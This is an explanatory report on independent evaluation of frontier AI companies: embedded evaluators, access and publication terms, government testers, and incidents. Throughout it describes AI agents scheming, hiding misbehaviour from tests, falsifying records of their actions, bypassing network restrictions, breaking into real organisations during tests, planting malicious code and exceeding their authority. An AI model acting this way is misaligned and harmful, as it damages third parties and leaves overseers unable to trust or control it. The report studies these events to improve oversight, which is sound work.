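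Late tests may also miss faults in the model itself. Apollo Research (2026) warned that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) applied this worry to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Evaluators can catch a scheming model after training if it misbehaves carelessly or if they can follow its reasoning, but otherwise they will miss it. Apollo thinks the same model would probably have been easier to catch halfway through training, before it learned to hide, but is very uncertain about this.

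Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. It also wants them to check whether the training data accidentally rewarded deception and to review how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose developers notice alarming thoughts in a model's chain of thought and train it on nicer examples. Each correction may be reasonable, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to write nicer thoughts. An evaluator who saw only the finished model wouldn't know this.

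Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But it argues that developers have little commercial reason to search for a hidden fault that doesn't make the product worse, while an outside team can build expertise by working for several companies. It also expects these assessments to cause no delay, since evaluators can work while training continues. Apollo planned to do such assessments itself, so it had an interest in the argument.

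### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Under the plan Anthropic described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which nobody can learn from testing a model.

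Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions. Besides the rules on ownership, payment and retaliation described earlier, the signatories asked for the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks. That access would include data, tools, offices and private conversations with relevant staff, though companies could withhold sensitive customer data.

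The signatories also wanted evaluators to control their own reports. Under their proposal, a company could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit. Evaluators could take their concerns straight to the company's board. The signatories didn't ask that evaluators be able to stop a release, or that companies be required to act on what evaluators find.

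### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum's letter came out. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will lead the work. Its staff will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess whether the models act as their developers intend.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though it isn't clear how much of this will pay for evaluation. Anthropic says the money will build capacity "in this area", while Accenture describes it more broadly as an investment in AI safety.

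Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. The Forum's conditions allow a flat fee, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with them. As Tom's Guide points out, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could probably afford to lose the evaluation work, whereas a small laboratory might not be able to. But Accenture risks more than the fee, because a damning report could also hurt the joint business.

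Anthropic says governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay evaluators, according to AFP. An evaluator's next payment would then depend less on what it reports, but Anthropic might still decide which evaluators to admit. Money also isn't the only possible source of bias. METR was discussing a role at Anthropic that it would fund itself, yet critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

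When Anthropic announced the partnership, it was still working out what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report. Anthropic's terms may therefore seem more generous than OpenAI's partly because it had given fewer details. In the announcement, which ITPro quotes, Anthropic also said that it would add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other AI developers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

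OpenAI tried deeper access before it made any pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

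On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, which it calls assessors. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gives the fullest account of the terms and quotes OpenAI and the assessors at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
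|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
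| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

Goodfire is more like a consultant than an inspector, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Helping developers fix faults may well make models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than an inspection would.

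Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether difficult tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so when OpenAI used them internally, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide checkpoints, training data and records of how its staff intervened in training. Apollo should therefore be able to try each kind of inspection it proposed in July, though only for particular models and periods.

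OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its publications, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not findings that OpenAI simply dislikes. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

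The limits on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning during training. If no record of the warning exists and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

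OpenAI could make Apollo's work more or less informative by choosing which staff Apollo meets. If five of 500 employees knew about a problem and Apollo spoke to 20 at random, it would have about a one in five chance of meeting at least one of them. OpenAI could raise that chance by sending the right people, or reduce it to zero by keeping them away. In the earlier example of a builder and a strict evaluator, the builder had reason to disclose a problem only if the evaluator was likely to discover it anyway. Being able to choose whom Apollo meets therefore gives OpenAI less reason to disclose problems.

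### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Several AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who she said help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main purpose. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the terms it describes largely match other accounts.

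The gap is clearest in METR's agreement with OpenAI. In October, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions. It wanted to survey many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't already approved, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

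Both sides can be right, because access can be deep within a narrow area. Training data and unreleased checkpoints are much more than evaluators usually get, but the access isn't employee-like, since an ordinary employee can talk to most colleagues without the company's permission. Even some critics consider the agreements a reasonable first step. The intended second round with Transluce would be one test of whether they are, since OpenAI says it would include more models and information about how test results affect release decisions.

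The criticism was sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety.

All three later said that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised so much, and says nobody had a good answer.

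OpenAI's stated reason is about how three people handled information, while their complaint is about the evaluators' access, so both accounts could be true. Regardless, other employees may now hesitate to speak openly to evaluators. The Forum's condition on retaliation wouldn't solve this, because it protects evaluators but not the employees who help them.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, according to one of its sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

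Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that it usually removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

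The companies' main concern is that evaluators could leak trade secrets to rivals. Apollo, which wants more access, accepts that this is a serious problem and distinguishes between two kinds of secret. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can copy. But an evaluator can remember a new training method that takes only a few sentences to describe, and no computer security can prevent that. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets.

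Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any workable system must protect evaluators' secrets as well as companies'. If a company sees an evaluator's test questions in advance, it could train its model to answer them, which would make the results misleading.

Some of the protections under discussion would make evaluation less useful. According to Reuters, the companies have considered having their own employees observe evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly. They have also considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and build expertise. Their ability to do so is one of Apollo's main arguments for using outsiders.

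Trade secrets are also hard to separate from evidence of risk. If a model learned to deceive people because of an unusual training method, that method is both valuable to competitors and essential to explaining the danger. The company and the evaluator may disagree in good faith about what to remove from the report.

A practical compromise is to let the evaluator say whether a redaction matters. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers don't see the missing text, but they know whether the evaluator thinks it matters. The summer pilot at OpenAI lacked this safeguard. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose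 what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

An evaluator can be under pressure even when nobody pays it or censors its findings. OpenAI first planned for METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack for two days, but the investigation took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement about what to write and remove. An auditor who fears losing a client is in a similar position, except that METR stood to lose access instead of a fee. A pooled fund would not remove that pressure while companies can refuse access.

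### Government testers

The AI Security Institute belongs to the British government, so AI companies don't control its budget or managers. The institute says its staff aim to test models that outperform the best earlier ones, either during training or after release. They may also retest a model after a major change, such as a new tool that lets it search the web, or after outside researchers discover a way to make it more capable.

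The institute still relies on the companies for early access. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are voluntary. The American centre had early access to an OpenAI agent and later tried to break into the released version. One reason for companies to cooperate without a legal duty is that governments can offer expertise on weapons and national security that the companies lack. But a tester who needs the company's permission lacks the main advantage of a government inspector, who can enter whether or not the builder agrees.

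### Advice without a veto

All these outsiders can advise an AI company, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". The people who make the release decision know the product and will answer for the result, but they also gain from an early release.

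An evaluator's strongest response to a company that ignores its advice is to publish a warning. The terms of publication therefore matter more for AI evaluators than for NASA's safety staff, who can sometimes delay a document by refusing to concur. An AI evaluator has little influence if its report appears months after a release or without its main evidence.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to make some of these voluntary arrangements compulsory. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors, which could help people identify who does this work but doesn't in itself oblige a company to commission an audit. The value of any compulsory audit will depend partly on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone checks the work, as it did in Gujarat.

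The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign the safety part of the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside test if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

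The White House accord of September 2026 created no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the one-page document doesn't say how outside reviews should work. A company could choose its own evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and insist on approving the report, and still claim to have kept its word. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although he thinks the same agreements break Altman's promise.

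## What evaluation has changed at AI companies so far

Outside evaluators have found faults that AI companies then fixed, but the clearest recent case of a company dropping a release for safety reasons followed tests by its own staff. The public usually learns what an evaluator found and what the company did next, but companies seldom publish what they had planned to do beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done the same without the evaluation.

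### Faults that outsiders found

AI companies publish a system card with each major release, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after working on the problem. It said its own staff had observed much the same fault in the early version, so it would probably have made the changes without Apollo.

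The American government's testers made a clearer difference in 2025, when they tried to break into ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new weaknesses, which at first seemed harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. But the testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the weaknesses with an attack on the model itself. In its account of working with the British and American institutes, OpenAI said it fixed both weaknesses within one business day. Without the testers, OpenAI's staff or a criminal might have found them later. The product was already on sale, so the testers improved a safeguard but didn't affect the decision to release.

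Both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. A company has little reason to report that it ignored good advice from an outsider, so these documents can't show how often that happens.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results on 27 August. Neither depended on the other for a fee, and as rivals, each stood to gain if the other's models did badly. But both knew they were writing reports on each other's models, which gave them a reason to be polite.

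Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). It switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, made things up, schemed or could be jailbroken (prompted in ways designed to get round their safety rules).

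OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models trained to reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Claude models often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, which avoids false answers but makes a model less useful.

The exchange couldn't have stopped a release, because all the models were already public. OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination. But GPT-5 launched only a few weeks after the tests, so OpenAI had probably already begun those improvements. The exchange may have done more to improve the companies' testing methods, since each could see faults in its models that its own tests had missed.

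Evaluation by a rival also depends on commercial relations. Engadget notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new models.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

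METR assessed a period of time rather than approving a product, so its report is hard to connect to any one decision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months after the report was published. If OpenAI tightened its controls in response to the report, the changes didn't prevent the attack.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. Comparing it with the first could show whether the companies had dealt with the weaknesses METR described, but not whether they did so because of METR.

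### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to exceed its authority without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

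Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy" when a task became difficult. This improvement may have contributed to the problem, and OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against the risk that it would do something unsafe or unauthorised.

This case shows that insiders can stop a release. They didn't need to negotiate for access to the model or wait for permission to report what they found. But they worked under unusual outside pressure. Since July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model had entered an Australian health database. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training,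 testing and tool use for its most capable models.

Altman had also backed calls for slower development that month. In simulations, the AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. After this, releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have seriously threatened OpenAI's reputation. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the same model with a warning in its system card. The press accounts don't give the model's scores or the standard it failed, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

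OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks with less human help, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work would do this badly. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how insiders would treat the kind of fault Apollo worries about, one that customers never notice.

Anthropic's staff had intervened in training months before the summer's incidents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments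 and reinstated those only after fixing them.

An outsider who tested only the finished model couldn't have proposed either step, so these examples support the view that evaluators need to be close to the work. But Anthropic published them in August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. It also admits that staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which left those environments in training too long. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule might have taken the warnings more seriously.

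### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a closer view of a company's failure than most tests do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

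Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, or one every seven minutes in an eight-hour day. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

These agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR said it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no specific case of lying.

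This is an extreme form of correlated misses, because a model may overlook or excuse the same behaviour when reading a transcript as it does when acting. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no small team could have read everything in six days, and without AI help the researchers would have had to use a small sample or OpenAI's own summary.

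The public still learned a good deal from the investigation. METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal its answers. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI drew partly on this work for its own report, so readers can't easily separate what the outsiders contributed from what OpenAI would have found anyway. It is fairly clear, though, that the outsiders widened the evidence by pressing for more data. OpenAI had initially chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A search for agents that had used the main channel for unauthorised messages brought the total to about 1,300.

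The investigation had little chance of changing OpenAI's safeguards directly, because its agreed scope excluded them. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted such investigations to cover the root causes and the remedies, and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

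### Outside tests that reached real organisations

Outside evaluation can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says all six runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that assesses models for several AI developers.

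The tests asked the models to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did. In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database that held real data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

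Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Such a rare failure can still become likely, because evaluators repeat each test so often. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and each run were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

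Three other companies later disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

| Company | When the public learned | Explanation |
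|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, which both sides could have caught |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | The same issue as the others, according to Irregular |

Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the firm declined to say whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular later explained that it had waited for its clients to comment publicly. The public therefore learned of Google's case about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. An evaluator with more freedom to publish could have given a full count sooner.

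### Who was responsible

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that both companies had missed chances to prevent the incidents. Neither had properly checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the models closely enough during them. Irregular attributed the choice of name to a human oversight and said the internet connection was unintended. It also pointed out that it had given the models the simulated target's addresses, and that they had attacked the real target without being told to. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to the test environment and said its model had mistaken a real website for part of the exercise. Meta also blamed the tester's configuration, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*.

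In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. If the later explanation is right, the tests exposed a dangerous fault in the models, but only by letting them harm other people.

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts also conflict. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular's spokesperson said the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic described Mythos 5 as going to "extensive lengths". Security experts criticised Irregular's account for leaving key questions open, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the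 account didn't give the total number of incidents.

Shirking may have played a part, since Anthropic could assume that Irregular had sealed its own environment, and Irregular could assume that Anthropic knew how the environment was set up. Irregular also had little time, usually 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither company noticed anything until Anthropic began its search on 23 July. The builder therefore found the evaluator's mistake, and it looked only because of another company's disclosure.

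The AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had a similar problem in a test it began on 25 July. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute found 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them. In the worst of the 19, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. The institute acknowledged that it hadn't told the models how they could use the internet.

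Financial independence from the companies therefore didn't prevent harm. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity within three days, and its staff contained it about an hour later, whereas the problem at Irregular went unnoticed for about three months. Two cases are too few to show that government testers are generally more careful. Companies' own tests can also cause harm, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test run by OpenAI. Some of these incidents came to light only because companies had started looking for them.

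### Pauses and new rules for testers

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It soon restarted its internal tests with better isolation and a monitor that can block a model's actions, but paused outside tests of unreleased models for longer. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Irregular disabled the faulty test, and the AI Security Institute stopped the tests related to its own incident. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the limits of outside tests, including when to allow internet access.

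By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside tests under new conditions. Evaluators must confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also check that every task is solvable, because a model that can't complete its task is more likely to look for a way round the rules. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

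These are some of the clearest changes in company practice to follow outside testing, but they followed accidents in the tests, not warnings from the evaluators. They should make similar accidents less likely, but they have drawbacks. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. The rules also give the company under evaluation more say over how its evaluators work, which slightly reduces their managerial independence. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients be able to find out months later whether their tests ran on a faulty setup.

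Anthropic also planned for METR to review the incidents independently. It was discussing access to all the transcripts in July and was still planning the review at the end of August.

### Time and money

Public figures on outside evaluation are incomplete. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI during its six-day investigation, or roughly $22,000 per researcher per day. The computing probably cost OpenAI less than that, since companies usually sell it at a profit. With a smaller allowance from OpenAI, METR would have had to examine less of the evidence. METR has also received free access and credits from other companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

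Irregular, a commercial business, announced that it had raised $80 million from investors and reached "millions" in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). Those figures cover the whole company, and the investment that Anthropic and Accenture plan may also pay for more than evaluation. None of these sums can be turned into a share of development cost like the one Easterbrook gave for software, and they don't show how long any release waited for an evaluator to finish.

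## Why the engineering evidence does not settle the question for AI

Outside evaluation of AI companies is too recent for anyone to compare the accidents of companies that allow it with those of companies that don't. Evidence from roads, weapons and factories doesn't settle the question either, because most of the engineering studies don't rule out other explanations for their results. AI development also differs from construction in ways that undermine some of their findings and hardly affect others.

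### Risky projects and careful companies

Clients often send evaluators to the projects that worry them most. A client might have 100 risky projects, each with a 40 per cent chance of failing without review, and 100 routine ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. If the client reviews 80 of the risky projects and 20 of the routine ones, and review halves the chance of failure for both kinds, an average of 16.5 reviewed projects will fail, compared with 12 unreviewed ones.

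| | Risky projects | Routine projects | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 80, of which 20% fail | 20, of which 2.5% fail | 16.5 out of 100 |
| Not reviewed | 20, of which 40% fail | 80, of which 5% fail | 12 out of 100 |

The review halved the failure rate among the projects it covered, from 33 to 16.5 per cent, but it looks harmful because only 12 per cent of the other projects failed. Comparing projects of similar risk would reveal the benefit. NASA can sort its projects by risk fairly well, using their cost and whether they carry astronauts. There is no agreed way to sort AI models by risk, and a company's own opinion of its model's risk is one of the things an evaluator is there to check.

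The bias can also make reviews look more effective than they are. Suppose careful companies' releases fail 4 per cent of the time and careless companies' releases 20 per cent, whether or not they are reviewed. If the careful companies invite evaluators for 80 of their 100 releases and the careless companies for 20 of their 100, about 7 per cent of reviewed releases will fail, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. The reviews will appear to prevent more than half of failures.

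Both biases probably affect AI. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was in early talks with several more organisations. A company that gives outsiders this much access may well be more careful than its rivals in other ways. But evaluators also arrive after something has gone wrong. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and then, according to Tom's Guide, the break-ins by Anthropic's models. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced its four assessors in the same week that California sued it over safety. A company that calls in evaluators after its worst summer will probably have fewer problems the next summer, even if the evaluators make no difference.

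The Gujarat trial deserves more weight than any other engineering evidence because its random assignment removes both biases. Norway's comparison groups of smaller and unreviewed roads remove them only partly.

### More scrutiny, more recorded failures

An evaluator who looks harder may find more failures even if fewer occur, a problem researchers call detection bias. Suppose a company's AI agents break out of their test environments 50 times a year and its staff notice 10 of these breakouts. An evaluator's advice then cuts the number to 25, and better monitoring catches 20 of them. Recorded failures have doubled even though actual failures have halved.

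AI companies' recent incident counts can easily depend on how hard the companies look for incidents and how well they record them. Anthropic found its six break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". He might have counted fewer at a company that kept poorer records.

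The number of recorded failures can also fall without any gain in safety. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarises a July 2026 paper on why visible misbehaviour was declining in leading models. The paper found that when companies train their products with reinforcement learning, the models become more inclined to do whatever they believe will earn a reward. Some of the decline may therefore come from models learning what their graders dislike.

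The Gujarat researchers dealt with detection bias by measuring emissions at reformed and control plants in one separate survey. An AI study could likewise have one team search equally hard for faults in reviewed and unreviewed models, without knowing which had been reviewed. Counting only failures that outsiders would notice anyway, such as a break-in at another company, would also help, but such failures are much rarer.

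New evaluators also tend to arrive with other reforms. Norway introduced bigger budgets along with its outside estimators, and NASA redesigned the shuttle's fuel tank while it was setting up its technical authority. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors at once, less than two months after the company paused training of its most capable models. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, the assessors, the pause or the lawsuit could be the reason. But each assessor covers a separate subject, so an improvement in only one subject would be some evidence that its assessor helped.

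### Too few releases

Even with perfect records, there may not be enough AI releases to detect a worthwhile effect. Let p₁ be the failure rate without an evaluator and p₂ the rate with one. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure of 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5 per cent risk of detecting an effect that doesn't exist and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent then takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 projects in each group.

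| Failure rate without and with an evaluator | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | About 80 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |

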